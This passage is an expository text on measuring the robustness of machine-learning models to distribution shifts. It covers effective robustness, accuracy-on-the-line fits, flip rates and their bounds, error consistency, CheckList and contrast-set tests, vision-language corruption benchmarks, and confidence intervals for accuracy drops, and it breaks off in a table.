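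Pathak and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on the backbone, the part of a detector that turns pixels into features. But a better backbone can also raise clean accuracy, so the relationship could be an effect of the measure. They report that after the first stage of training, GLEE-Lite and GLEE-Plus, two sizes of one detector, score 42.6 and 44.0 on clean images but 23.0 and 36.2 on pixelated ones. The 1.4-point difference on clean images can hardly explain the 13-point difference on pixelated ones, so this pair supports their conclusion. Comparing networks with nearly equal clean accuracy is the simplest way to control for this confounder, provided such networks exist.

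A smaller drop is weaker evidence of robustness when the comparison is between data sets. On ODinW-13, a group of 13 detection data sets, the detectors kept about 0.6 of their accuracy under strong pixelation, nearly twice as much as on COCO or LVIS, two other benchmarks. Pathak and colleagues attribute the difference to the images in ODinW-13. About half of them contain a single object, compared with 12% in COCO, and only about a tenth of the objects are very small. They warn that ODinW-13 can make detectors seem more robust than they are.

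### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed subtracting whatever clean accuracy already predicts. For a network *f* with accuracy acc₁ on clean data and acc₂ on changed data, effective robustness is

*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*)),

where *β*(*x*) is the accuracy on changed data that one would expect of an ordinary network with clean accuracy *x*. Taori and colleagues estimated *β* from 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any special technique for robustness. They fitted a straight line after a logit transform, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which has nearly the same effect as the probit. A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however large its drop.

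If ordinary networks with clean accuracies of 90% and 60% typically reach 78% and 55% on the changed data, A is 2 points better than expected and B is 3 points worse. To calculate this, the tester also needs results for many other networks on both data sets, which a company checking its own product may not have.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks in 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added blur, and others were natural, such as photographs of objects in varied scenes, neighbouring frames of a video, and ImageNetV2. They chose natural sets whose labels people had checked thoroughly, so an ideal classifier should show no substantial drop in performance on them.

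Most techniques meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on the natural changes. Training on far more data sometimes helped a little. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a network trained with 300 million extra images, dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same images scored 0.23 points lower than expected.

A network can also rise above the line by getting worse. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than the same networks without adversarial training. They were above the line only because their clean accuracy had fallen so far. Taori and colleagues therefore also report a technique's "relative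 robustness", the change it causes in acc₂, and they want both this and effective robustness to be positive. Pathak and colleagues later used the same name for a different quantity.

*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting where road users will move, also separates how well a predictor performs from how much its performance drops. Its "quality" measure is the error of a naive baseline divided by the tested predictor's error on changed data. Its "stability" measure is the predictor's error in a setting without the change divided by its error on changed data. (Elsewhere, stability means that outputs stay the same.) Suppose the naive baseline is off by 4 metres on changed data. A predictor whose error rises from 1 metre to 2 has a quality of 2 and a stability of 0.5, while one whose error rises from 3 metres to 3.2 has a quality of 1.25 and a stability of 0.94. The first predictor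 is less stable but still more accurate on the changed data.

### Do artificial changes predict natural ones?

Artificial changes to images are easy to produce, but Taori and colleagues found little sign on ImageNetV2 that robustness to them carries over to natural changes. Among networks with a robustness technique or extra training data, the correlation between effective robustness under image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For adversarial attacks it was −0.05. A good mCE, which averages error over many corruptions, is therefore weak evidence about how a network will handle new photographs.

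One reason for caution is that the gains Taori and colleagues single out on ordinary changes of data set are only 1 to 2 points, while chance alone can shift accuracy on 10,000 test images by up to about a point. With gains this small, a low correlation is likely even if some robustness does carry over.

The result also depends on which natural change the tester picks. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, a network trained with two kinds of artificial alteration was 11.2 points above the line. *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced both that data set and one of the two training methods. Its conclusions about artificial changes are more hopeful than the pessimistic ones of Taori and colleagues, partly because the tests differed.

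Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new data sets better than the average across corruptions did. But training networks on brightness changes or blur did not give them substantial effective robustness on those data sets. A corruption that helps predict how networks will rank may therefore not help in training them.

The same question applies to pairs of natural changes. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) studies it for language models with a partial correlation. It scores copies of a model saved during training on the original task and on several changed test sets, removes the part of each changed score that the original score predicts, and correlates what remains. Without this removal, scores on two changed sets would correlate mainly because better models do better on both.

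### How general is the line?

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary networks lie close to a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. They fitted lines after a probit transform.

| Clean data | Changed data | *R*² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A later replication, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
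| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other camera locations, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, training for longer, using a fraction of the data or changing the training settings moved models along the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on the changed data. The most accurate ordinary model is therefore usually also the best on the changed data, and a developer can often improve performance there more by raising clean accuracy than by adding a robustness technique.

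The wildlife results show how much effective robustness depends on the models chosen for the fit. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the wildlife photographs, so a pretrained model could look unusually robust compared with models trained from scratch but ordinary compared with other pretrained models. Changing the baseline can also reverse the ranking of A and B. If the expected accuracies were 83% for A and 49% for B, instead of 78% and 55%, A would be 3 points below expectation and B 3 points above.

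For some changes, no line usefully relates clean accuracy to accuracy on the changed data. On tissue slides from a hospital not represented in the training data, models with 95% clean accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Large differences remained even after Miller and colleagues averaged the results for each type of model over ten training runs. Clean accuracy barely predicts performance at the new hospital, so each model needs testing there.

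Gaussian noise was another exception. On CIFAR-10 images with noise added independently to each pixel, *R*² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together. This agrees with their mathematical model, in which a line appears if the changed data have the same covariance as the clean data up to a scaling factor. They have no general theory of which changes produce a line, so a tester has to plot the results to find out.

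### Networks trained on different data

CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions from the web, appeared to be the main exception to the line, with far higher effective robustness than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that much of this gain came from the choice of clean test set.

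They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the changed data. With ImageNet as the clean set, the YFCC models were mostly above the line for ImageNet models, but with a clean set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models were mostly above the line for YFCC models. This happened because a model does worse on clean data from a source it was not trained on, which lowers the accuracy expected of it on changed data and makes its actual result look better.

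Their remedy is to predict from two clean accuracies, *x* and *y*, one for each source of training data:

logit *β*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁ · logit(*x*) + *w*₂ · logit(*y*) + *b*.

Fitting a plane instead of a line reduced average effective robustness over four changed data sets from 5.96 points to zero for models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images. On ImageNet-R, the fit's *R*² rose from 0.216 to 0.982.

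Part of this improvement was bound to happen, because Shi and colleagues scored the same models they had used to fit the plane, and a plane has one more adjustable parameter than a line. Their results for models left out of the fit are more convincing. For publicly available CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though it was still 7.5 on ImageNet-R.

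At the same ImageNet accuracy, CLIP models trained on LAION still recognise sketches better, which matters to someone who has to sort sketches. After the correction, the explanation for this advantage is different training data rather than a more robust kind of model. The correction requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it can't be applied to the many large models whose developers keep that private. Those models may even have been trained on images like those in the "changed" set, in which case the set would contain little that is new to them.

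### When higher clean accuracy goes with lower robustness

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the line can also slope downwards. Wrong labels in the training data, combined with nuisance features that have no bearing on the true class, are enough to make clean and changed accuracy negatively correlated. Memorisation is a plausible mechanism, because a network can fit a mislabelled photograph only by relying on some irrelevant detail of it. This does little harm while such details vary in the usual way, but a change of source can alter all of them at once. When the correlation is negative, the network with the highest clean accuracy would be the wrong choice.

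Spurious correlations, such as sea in the background of most photographs of ships, can bend the line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that when such correlations are present, the relationship between accuracy on clean data and accuracy on changed data is moon-shaped. They also affect a method of estimating the line without labelled data. Where the line holds, plotting how often pairs of networks agree on clean and on changed data gives a line with the same slope and intercept as the one for accuracy, so a tester can use agreement to predict accuracy. With a spurious correlation, agreement formed its own moon shape above the one for accuracy. Networks that share a misleading cue agree on the same wrong answers, so a prediction based on agreement would be too optimistic.

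Researchers usually use *R*² to judge whether the line holds. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies tabular data converted into text embeddings, does the same but replaces accuracy with macro F1 because a change of data source often alters the class balance too. *R*² can mislead when the networks form two clusters, one that learned nothing and one that learned the task well. A line through both clusters will have a high *R*² even if clean accuracy predicts nothing within either.

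### A changed set may also be a harder set

Two separately collected test sets can differ in difficulty as well as in the property under test. ImageNetV2 was not deliberately made different from the original ImageNet test set, yet accuracy on it was more than 11 points lower on average. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts: an advantage on the old set from years of tuning networks to it, a systematic difference between the two sources of images, and chance in drawing the new sample. Chance accounts for at most about one point. If tuning were the main cause, the latest networks should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. This comparison would not reveal a loss from tuning that was equal for all networks. Still, a difference between the images is the most likely cause.

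To see how much the choice of images matters, they built three test sets from the same pool of candidates. The sets differed in selection frequency, the share of paid workers who agreed that an image showed its class.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
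| The highest available for each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The same networks could therefore appear to lose 12 points or gain 2, although Recht and colleagues had checked all three sets for wrong labels. Selection frequency can't fully explain difficulty, because the networks scored much higher on the original set, which averaged 0.71, than on the set that averaged 0.73. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) instead uses a model to score how confusing each image is. It finds that the changed sets contain more of the confusing images, and that this is a major source of the fall in accuracy.

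Choosing test images that a particular network misclassifies distorts the comparison even more. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on this set. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A large drop on such a set therefore partly reflects how similar a network is to ResNet-50.

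People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so the new images are harder for networks but not in general. Miller and colleagues also separated the two causes of a drop by taking networks trained on ImageNet and testing them on CIFAR-10 and its replication. The networks had not trained on either set, so their training gave them no advantage on the original. The drop shrank but did not disappear. This means part of the usual drop comes from training on data like the original set, and part comes from the replication being harder for current networks whatever they trained on.

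A similar check would help with the German speech recogniser. If a recogniser built for Austrian German also makes more errors on the Austrian recordings than on the German ones, the Austrian recordings are probably harder for reasons other than dialect, such as the telephones used. If it makes fewer errors on the Austrian recordings, the German system's drop in performance is much more likely to be due to dialect.

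## What does comparing answers pair by pair reveal?

A drop in accuracy is a difference between two totals, so answers that get worse and answers that get better partly cancel out. Comparing the answers pair by pair shows both kinds of change. In this invented test, a network classifies 1,000 clean inputs and a perturbed copy of each, which has the same true class as the original.

| | Right on perturbed input | Wrong on perturbed input | Total |
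|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean input | 850 | 60 | 910 |
| Wrong on clean input | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 91% to 89%, a net loss of 20 right answers, but 100 answers changed: 60 from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. A network that lost 20 right answers and gained none would have the same drop in accuracy but be much steadier. The significance test for paired results also uses the 60 losses and 40 gains rather than the two totals.

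The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the predicted class changes. With two classes, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so the flip rate here is 10%. With more classes, it could be as high as 15%, because the network may also have changed its answer on any of the 50 pairs it got wrong both times, such as by calling a fox a dog and then a cat.

The one-way flip rate counts only the pairs that go from right to wrong. Here it is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. Dividing by the 910 pairs that started out right gives 6.6%, the chance that the perturbation makes a right answer wrong. The tester needs the true answers to calculate the one-way flip rate, but not to calculate the flip rate.

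### Two bounds

If the true class is the same for both inputs of every pair, the drop in accuracy cannot exceed the flip rate. Let *L* be the share of pairs that go from right to wrong and *G* the share that go from wrong to right. Clean accuracy is the share of pairs right both times plus *L*, and perturbed accuracy is that same share plus *G*. Therefore

drop = *L* − *G* ≤ *L* ≤ flip rate.

The last step holds because an answer can go from right to wrong only if the predicted class changes. Testers can therefore use unlabelled data to limit how far accuracy could have fallen. If a tester perturbs 100,000 unlabelled photographs and the predicted class changes on 3% of them, accuracy on those photographs fell by at most three percentage points, whatever their true classes are.

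A similar bound holds for regression. Let *dᵢ* = *f*(*xᵢ′*) − *f*(*xᵢ*) be the change in the output for pair *i*, and let *D* = √(Σ*dᵢ*² / *n*) be its root mean square. If the true value stays the same, the error on the perturbed input is *eᵢ* + *dᵢ*, where *eᵢ* is the error on the clean input. Squaring and averaging gives

RMSE_perturbed² = RMSE_clean² + 2 · mean(*eᵢdᵢ*) + *D*².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, mean(*eᵢdᵢ*) is at most RMSE_clean · *D*. The right-hand side is then at most (RMSE_clean + *D*)², so RMSE can rise by at most *D*. Swapping the clean and perturbed inputs shows that RMSE can also fall by at most *D*. For example, if a temperature forecaster has an RMSE of 2 degrees and noise changes its forecasts by a root mean square of 0.3 degrees, its RMSE under noise is between 1.7 and 2.3 degrees.

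Neither bound works in reverse, because accuracy or RMSE can stay the same while the answers change. If 60 of 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, accuracy would not change, although at least 12% of the answers did. If a forecaster is 3 degrees too high on every clean input and 3 degrees too low on every perturbed one, its RMSE is 3 degrees both times, but each forecast has moved by 6 degrees.

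The bounds also limit only the loss, so they don't show how good the network was to begin with. The inspector that always answers "no crack" has a flip rate of zero but never finds a crack. Reports should therefore give clean accuracy alongside the flip rate, preferably using a measure that this inspector would fail, such as the share of cracks found.

### How far the output moves

A flip shows that the output crossed a boundary between classes, but not how far it moved. If the network outputs class probabilities, the total variation distance can measure this movement. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and it ranges from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with no overlap.

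| Clean probabilities | Perturbed probabilities | Distance | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.40 | No |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02 | Yes |

The pair that didn't flip is more worrying, because a slightly stronger perturbation might flip it. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a software library, Robustness Metrics, whose definition of stability covers both the prediction and the predicted probabilities.

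Distances between probabilities are harder to compare across networks. Some networks give probabilities near 0 or 1 for almost everything, so any flip changes their probabilities by a large amount. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich counted flips instead of using probabilities in their measures.

### Flips from frame to frame

Their data set for this purpose, ImageNet-P, is a companion to ImageNet-C with much gentler perturbations. It contains ten sequences for each ImageNet validation image, one per perturbation, and each sequence has more than 30 frames. In one sequence the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, and in others it slowly brightens, tilts or rotates.

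For eight of the perturbations, each frame alters the one before it, and Hendrycks and Dietterich count how often the predicted class changes between neighbouring frames. For the two kinds of noise, the frames have no natural order, so the researchers compare every noisy frame with the clean one. The "flip probability" is the share of these comparisons in which the predicted class changes. The "flip rate" is this share divided by AlexNet's, and its average over the ten perturbations is the mean flip rate. Like the mean corruption error, the mean flip rate gives more weight to the perturbations that AlexNet handled well.

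Comparing neighbouring frames can give a very different result from comparing each frame with the clean first frame. Suppose a sequence has 31 frames, and the network answers "cat" for the first 15 and "dog" for the other 16. The answer changes in only one of the 30 neighbouring pairs (3%), but 16 of the 30 later frames (53%) get a different answer from the clean frame. If the network alternates between "cat" and "dog", the answer changes in every neighbouring pair, but only half of the later frames get a different answer from the clean frame. Comparing neighbours is therefore better at detecting flicker, which matters in video, while comparing with the clean frame is better at detecting a lasting change of answer.

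For software that shows its five best guesses, ImageNet-P also has a measure that penalises changes in which guesses appear and in their order. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness on ImageNet-P and on ImageNet-C are distinct, so a good mean corruption error doesn't guarantee steady answers. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) nevertheless reports significant gains on both data sets from one training method. The method includes RandAugment, which alters training images at random, and some of the gain may come from alterations that resemble those in the tests.

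### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate sets of answers agree on many inputs by chance alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa, calculated from whether each answer is right or wrong. If the two sets have accuracies *p* and *q* and their errors are independent, both answers will be right, or both wrong, on a share

*c*_exp = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

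of the inputs. If *c*_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

For the 1,000 pairs, *c*_obs is 0.90. Independent errors would give 0.91 × 0.89 + 0.09 × 0.11 = 0.82, so κ is only 0.45. The steadier network, which lost 20 right answers and gained none, has the same two accuracies, and so the same drop, but its κ is 0.89.

Error consistency doesn't expose a network that always gives the same answer. Such a network is right on exactly the same items before and after the perturbation, so it scores a perfect 1. If the tester calculates kappa from the predicted classes instead, observed and chance agreement are both 1. The formula then divides zero by zero, so the tester can at least see that something is wrong.

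Geirhos and colleagues designed error consistency to compare two observers on the same images, rather than one network on pairs of images. They compared 16 standard image classifiers with ten people, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. The images included 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

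In all three experiments, the networks agreed with one another even more than people agreed with one another. After the correction for chance, agreement between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and on the images with conflicting textures. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% accuracy and networks 54%, so if their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 52% of the pictures, which could look like substantial agreement without the correction.

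Error consistency matters for robustness when an engineer adds a second network to catch the mistakes of the first. If both tend to fail on the same disturbed images, the second adds little protection, however accurate it is. Low error consistency is a better sign, because the errors then fall on different images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that high consistency does not prove that two networks work in the same way, because different methods can produce the same answers.

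### Answers that should change

So far, both inputs in every pair had the same true answer, but a tester can also use pairs whose answer should change in a known way. Software engineers call both kinds of check metamorphic tests. They are useful when the tester knows how two outputs should relate but doesn't know the right output for either input.

When a network steers a car from camera images, there may be no single correct steering angle for a photograph of a road. A tester can still add light rain to the photograph and require the angle to stay within, say, 2 degrees of the original output. Mirroring the photograph should reverse the angle. A network that outputs "5 degrees left" for both the original and the mirror image fails the mirror test because its output stayed the same when it should have changed to "5 degrees right".

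Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted metamorphic tests to language software in CheckList, a method and tool presented in *Beyond Accuracy*. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typing error. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should either move the answer in a certain direction or leave it unchanged. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message should not make its sentiment more positive. CheckList also includes simple labelled examples, which do not need pairs.

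Ribeiro and colleagues applied the paired tests to unlabelled tweets addressed to airlines. They tested three commercial sentiment analysis systems, as sold in November 2019, and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. The figures are percentage failure rates.

| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
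| Add a random link or user name | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Replace a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Replace a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Add a positive phrase | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The first four rows are invariance tests. A model fails one only if its prediction changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1, so the flip rates are at least as high as these figures. The last two rows are directional tests, which a model fails if its sentiment score moves the wrong way by more than 0.1. The pattern of failures is more useful than any average of them. Google's system failed especially often on tests involving place names and negative phrases, while Amazon's often failed those involving links and user names.

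CheckList also helped the team behind Microsoft's model, who already knew their system well. In a session of about five hours, they came up with some 30 tests, about half of them paired. They had time to implement only about 20, but still found many bugs that their own extensive testing had missed. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) applies software testing to language models that pick up a task from examples in their prompt, and discusses CheckList as related work.

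The 2025 ISO/IEC draft uses CheckList to illustrate direct tests of robustness. A system passes if the share of failed test cases is below a threshold the organisation set in advance. But a model that gave every tweet the same score would pass all six tests in the table, including the directional ones, because its score would never move the wrong way.

Tests in which the answer must change would detect such a model. Ribeiro and colleagues ran some on BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. Replacing a name in both questions should not change the answer, but BERT failed in 11.8% of cases and RoBERTa in 9.4%. Replacing the name in only one question should make their meanings different, but BERT failed in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%, often because the model kept its original answer when it should have changed it.

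### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built test sets by editing existing examples slightly, usually in ways that change the right answer. They worried that a model can score well on ordinary tests by using shortcuts, such as a word that appears mostly with one answer. The shortcut fails when an edit keeps most of the wording but reverses the meaning.

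Experts on each of ten data sets edited test items by hand, without checking the edits against a model, to avoid tailoring them to one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes. Besides accuracy, Gardner and colleagues report contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets both the original item and all its edited versions right. Team members who had not written the edits also took the test, on at least 100 pairs from each of four data sets. All figures are in per cent.

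| Data set | Model, original | Model, edited | Contrast consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Perspectrum (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a phrase refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

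On film reviews, the model matched people on the originals but scored about ten points below them on the edited versions. A model that gave the same answer before and after each edit would have a contrast consistency of zero wherever the edit changed the right answer, however well it did on the originals.

One of the lowest results came from a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded". The parser was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited sentences, but it got both sentences in a pair right only 17.3% of the time. If each sentence has exactly two possible readings and the edit always switches the right one, the parser kept the same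 reading in about 76% of pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it relied mostly on the words before the phrase rather than on the phrase itself.

Consistency figures cannot be compared between data sets, partly because a model has to get every edited version right and some sets contain more of them than others. A high figure also does not show that a model has mastered the task, because the experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

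### Similar drops, different flip rates

Recent work on vision-language models shows that a drop in accuracy can miss much of what changes in a model's answers. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce Bench-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions about images, in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. They applied 19 perturbations at five severities to each image, kept the question and answer options the same, and tested 13 models. These are the combined results for all models and perturbed images.

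| Clean answer | Perturbed answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.91% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.04% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.82% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.23% |

Accuracy drops by 7.2 points, but correctness changes on 16.9% of pairs. The models' average flip rate, the share of pairs on which the chosen answer changes, is 23.8%, so on about 7% of pairs they switched from one wrong option to another. The next table shows five of the models, with flip rates calculated from the share of unchanged answers that Sui and colleagues report.

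| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1% | 4.0 | 26.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5% | 4.9 | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 59.4% | 8.9 | 20.2% |
| Idefics3-Llama3 | 56.1% | 9.4 | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 11.5 | 24.7% |

Falcon2 has the smallest accuracy drop of the 13 models, but it changes its answer more often than DeepSeek, whose drop is more than twice as large. Falcon2 answers fewer than half the clean questions correctly, so it has fewer correct answers to lose and more wrong ones that may become correct by chance. DeepSeek and Idefics3 have nearly the same accuracy drop, but the rates at which they change their answers differ by nine percentage points.

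These flip rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions because Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and kept only some of those on which three small models' answers varied with severity. They present Bench-C as a diagnostic tool, not an estimate of how often models fail.

They also measure damage that leaves the answer unchanged. Let *C* be the gap between a model's confidence in its chosen option and the ideal, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let *S* be the entropy of the probabilities, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it rates all options equally. With Δ for the change from clean to perturbed and [*z*]₊ for *z* if positive and 0 otherwise, their Robustness Alignment Score is

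RAS = −Δ*C* − [Δ*C*]₊ · [−Δ*S*]₊ − [Δ*S*]₊ · [−Δ*C*]₊.

If a right answer's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, *C* rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the score is −0.3, as long as entropy rises too. The second term adds a penalty when the gap grows while the model becomes more certain. The third term reduces the credit for a smaller gap when the model becomes less certain. This reduction is questionable when both answers are wrong, because becoming less certain is then an improvement.

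When the answer stayed right, the average score was only −0.019 and confidence fell by about two percentage points, so this hidden damage is small on average, though it may be large for some questions. When the answer went from right to wrong, the average score was −0.709.

Sui and colleagues found that stronger perturbations hurt a model's performance on questions it had answered correctly but seemed to improve it on those it had got wrong. They interpret the gains as instability, which is reasonable. The first group can only lose correct answers and the second can only gain them, so even a perturbation that made the model guess would produce this pattern.

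### Did the change preserve the right answer?

Both bounds assume that the perturbation leaves the true answer alone. If it changes the true class in a share *q* of the pairs, an answer can go from right to wrong without a flip, and the first bound weakens to

drop ≤ flip rate + *q*.

The digit reader that still outputs "6" for every 6 turned upside down is the extreme case. Its flip rate is zero and *q* is 1, but its accuracy falls from 100% to zero. The opposite mistake is to count a justified change as a failure. Heavy rain should not alter how a car steers round a bend, but it should make the car slow down, so a pair of photographs that differ only in the rain can test whether steering stays the same, but a lower speed in the rain should not count as an error.

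The simplest check is to have people answer a sample of the perturbed inputs. In Gardner and colleagues' test on Quoref, people lost 6.8 points on the edited items and the model lost 15.1, so nearly half of the model's loss may come from edits that made the items harder or less clear. On film reviews, people lost only 0.4 points, so the model's loss of 9.6 is much better evidence of a weakness in the model.

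ImageNet-P reduces the risk of changing what a picture shows by keeping each step small, such as sliding the picture by one pixel. This almost never changes the content, but it tests only mild disturbances. Stronger perturbations reveal more failures but require more checking that the content is still the same.

### Can altered training images predict test results?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a bolder claim for such comparisons in *Practical Assessment of Generalization Performance Robustness for Deep Networks via Contrastive Examples*. They claim that networks' accuracy on altered versions of their own training images predicts which networks will do best on a separate test set. Their method, ContRE, uses RandAugment to create these altered images, which they call "contrastive examples", and measures each network's accuracy on them.

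The table gives the rank correlation between test accuracy and accuracy on the training images after each kind of alteration. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Alteration of the training images | CIFAR-10 (14 networks) | CIFAR-100 (14 networks) | ImageNet (27 networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre crop | 0.702 | 0.677 | 0.953 |
| Random rotation | 0.938 | 0.653 | 0.910 |
| RandAugment | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.970 |
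| RandAugment, controlling for training accuracy | 0.938 | 0.962 | 0.774 |

On the two CIFAR sets, most networks classify nearly all their training images correctly, so ordinary training accuracy barely distinguishes them. Their accuracy on the altered copies is therefore close to 1 minus the one-way flip rate, and these results are good evidence that flips carry information about test accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy on the centre crop, which serves as ordinary training accuracy, already gives a correlation of 0.953, so the altered images add little.

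The prediction is weaker in some other cases. The correlation was 0.86 for 18 networks of the same design with different training settings, and 0.75 for networks trained on a fifth of the data. The correlation also depends on how RandAugment is set up, ranging from 0.50 to 0.98 across 12 combinations of the number and strength of the alterations. When the networks had already trained with RandAugment, ContRE still reached 0.92, but flipping the images instead gave 0.98.

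A later version, *ContRE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023), presents the same main correlations as a measure of robustness. This goes further than the evidence, because the test images were clean. The 2021 paper contains a more relevant result. Accuracy on altered training images had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.99 with accuracy on test images altered in the same way. Wu and colleagues offer this result only as a check that the alterations do not spoil the images.

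That result covers only the alterations in RandAugment, not haze or a new camera. Networks with higher clean accuracy also tend to do better on altered data, which could explain much of the correlation. A stricter test would use alterations outside RandAugment and check whether ContRE still predicts the ranking among networks with the same clean accuracy.

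## How much test data is needed before a measured drop can be trusted?

A test set is a sample, so the drop measured on it will differ from the drop over all the inputs the network will receive. In the example of 1,000 pairs, 60 answers went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 2 points. Another 1,000 inputs might have given a drop of 1 or 3 points. The likely size of the error depends on the number of independent inputs and on how many answers changed.

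### Three confidence intervals

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over repeated samples, or how much it typically varies by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formulas for tests of language models, treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The same formulas apply when the test items are photographs.

For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* independent inputs,

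SE = √( *a*(1 − *a*) / *n* ),

and the 95% confidence interval is *a* ± 1.96 · SE. The 95% describes the method: if many testers each drew a new sample and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

If the clean and perturbed accuracies come from separate sets, such as recordings from Germany and from Austria, the standard error of the drop is

SE_separate = √( SE_clean² + SE_perturbed² ).

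If they come from pairs, each pair contributes +1 to the drop when a right answer becomes wrong, −1 when a wrong answer becomes right, and 0 otherwise. With *L* and *G* as the shares of losses and gains, the average is *L* − *G* and the average square is *L* + *G*, so

SE_paired = √( (*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)²) / *n* ).

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
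| Clean accuracy | 91% | 0.9 | 89.2% to 92.8% |
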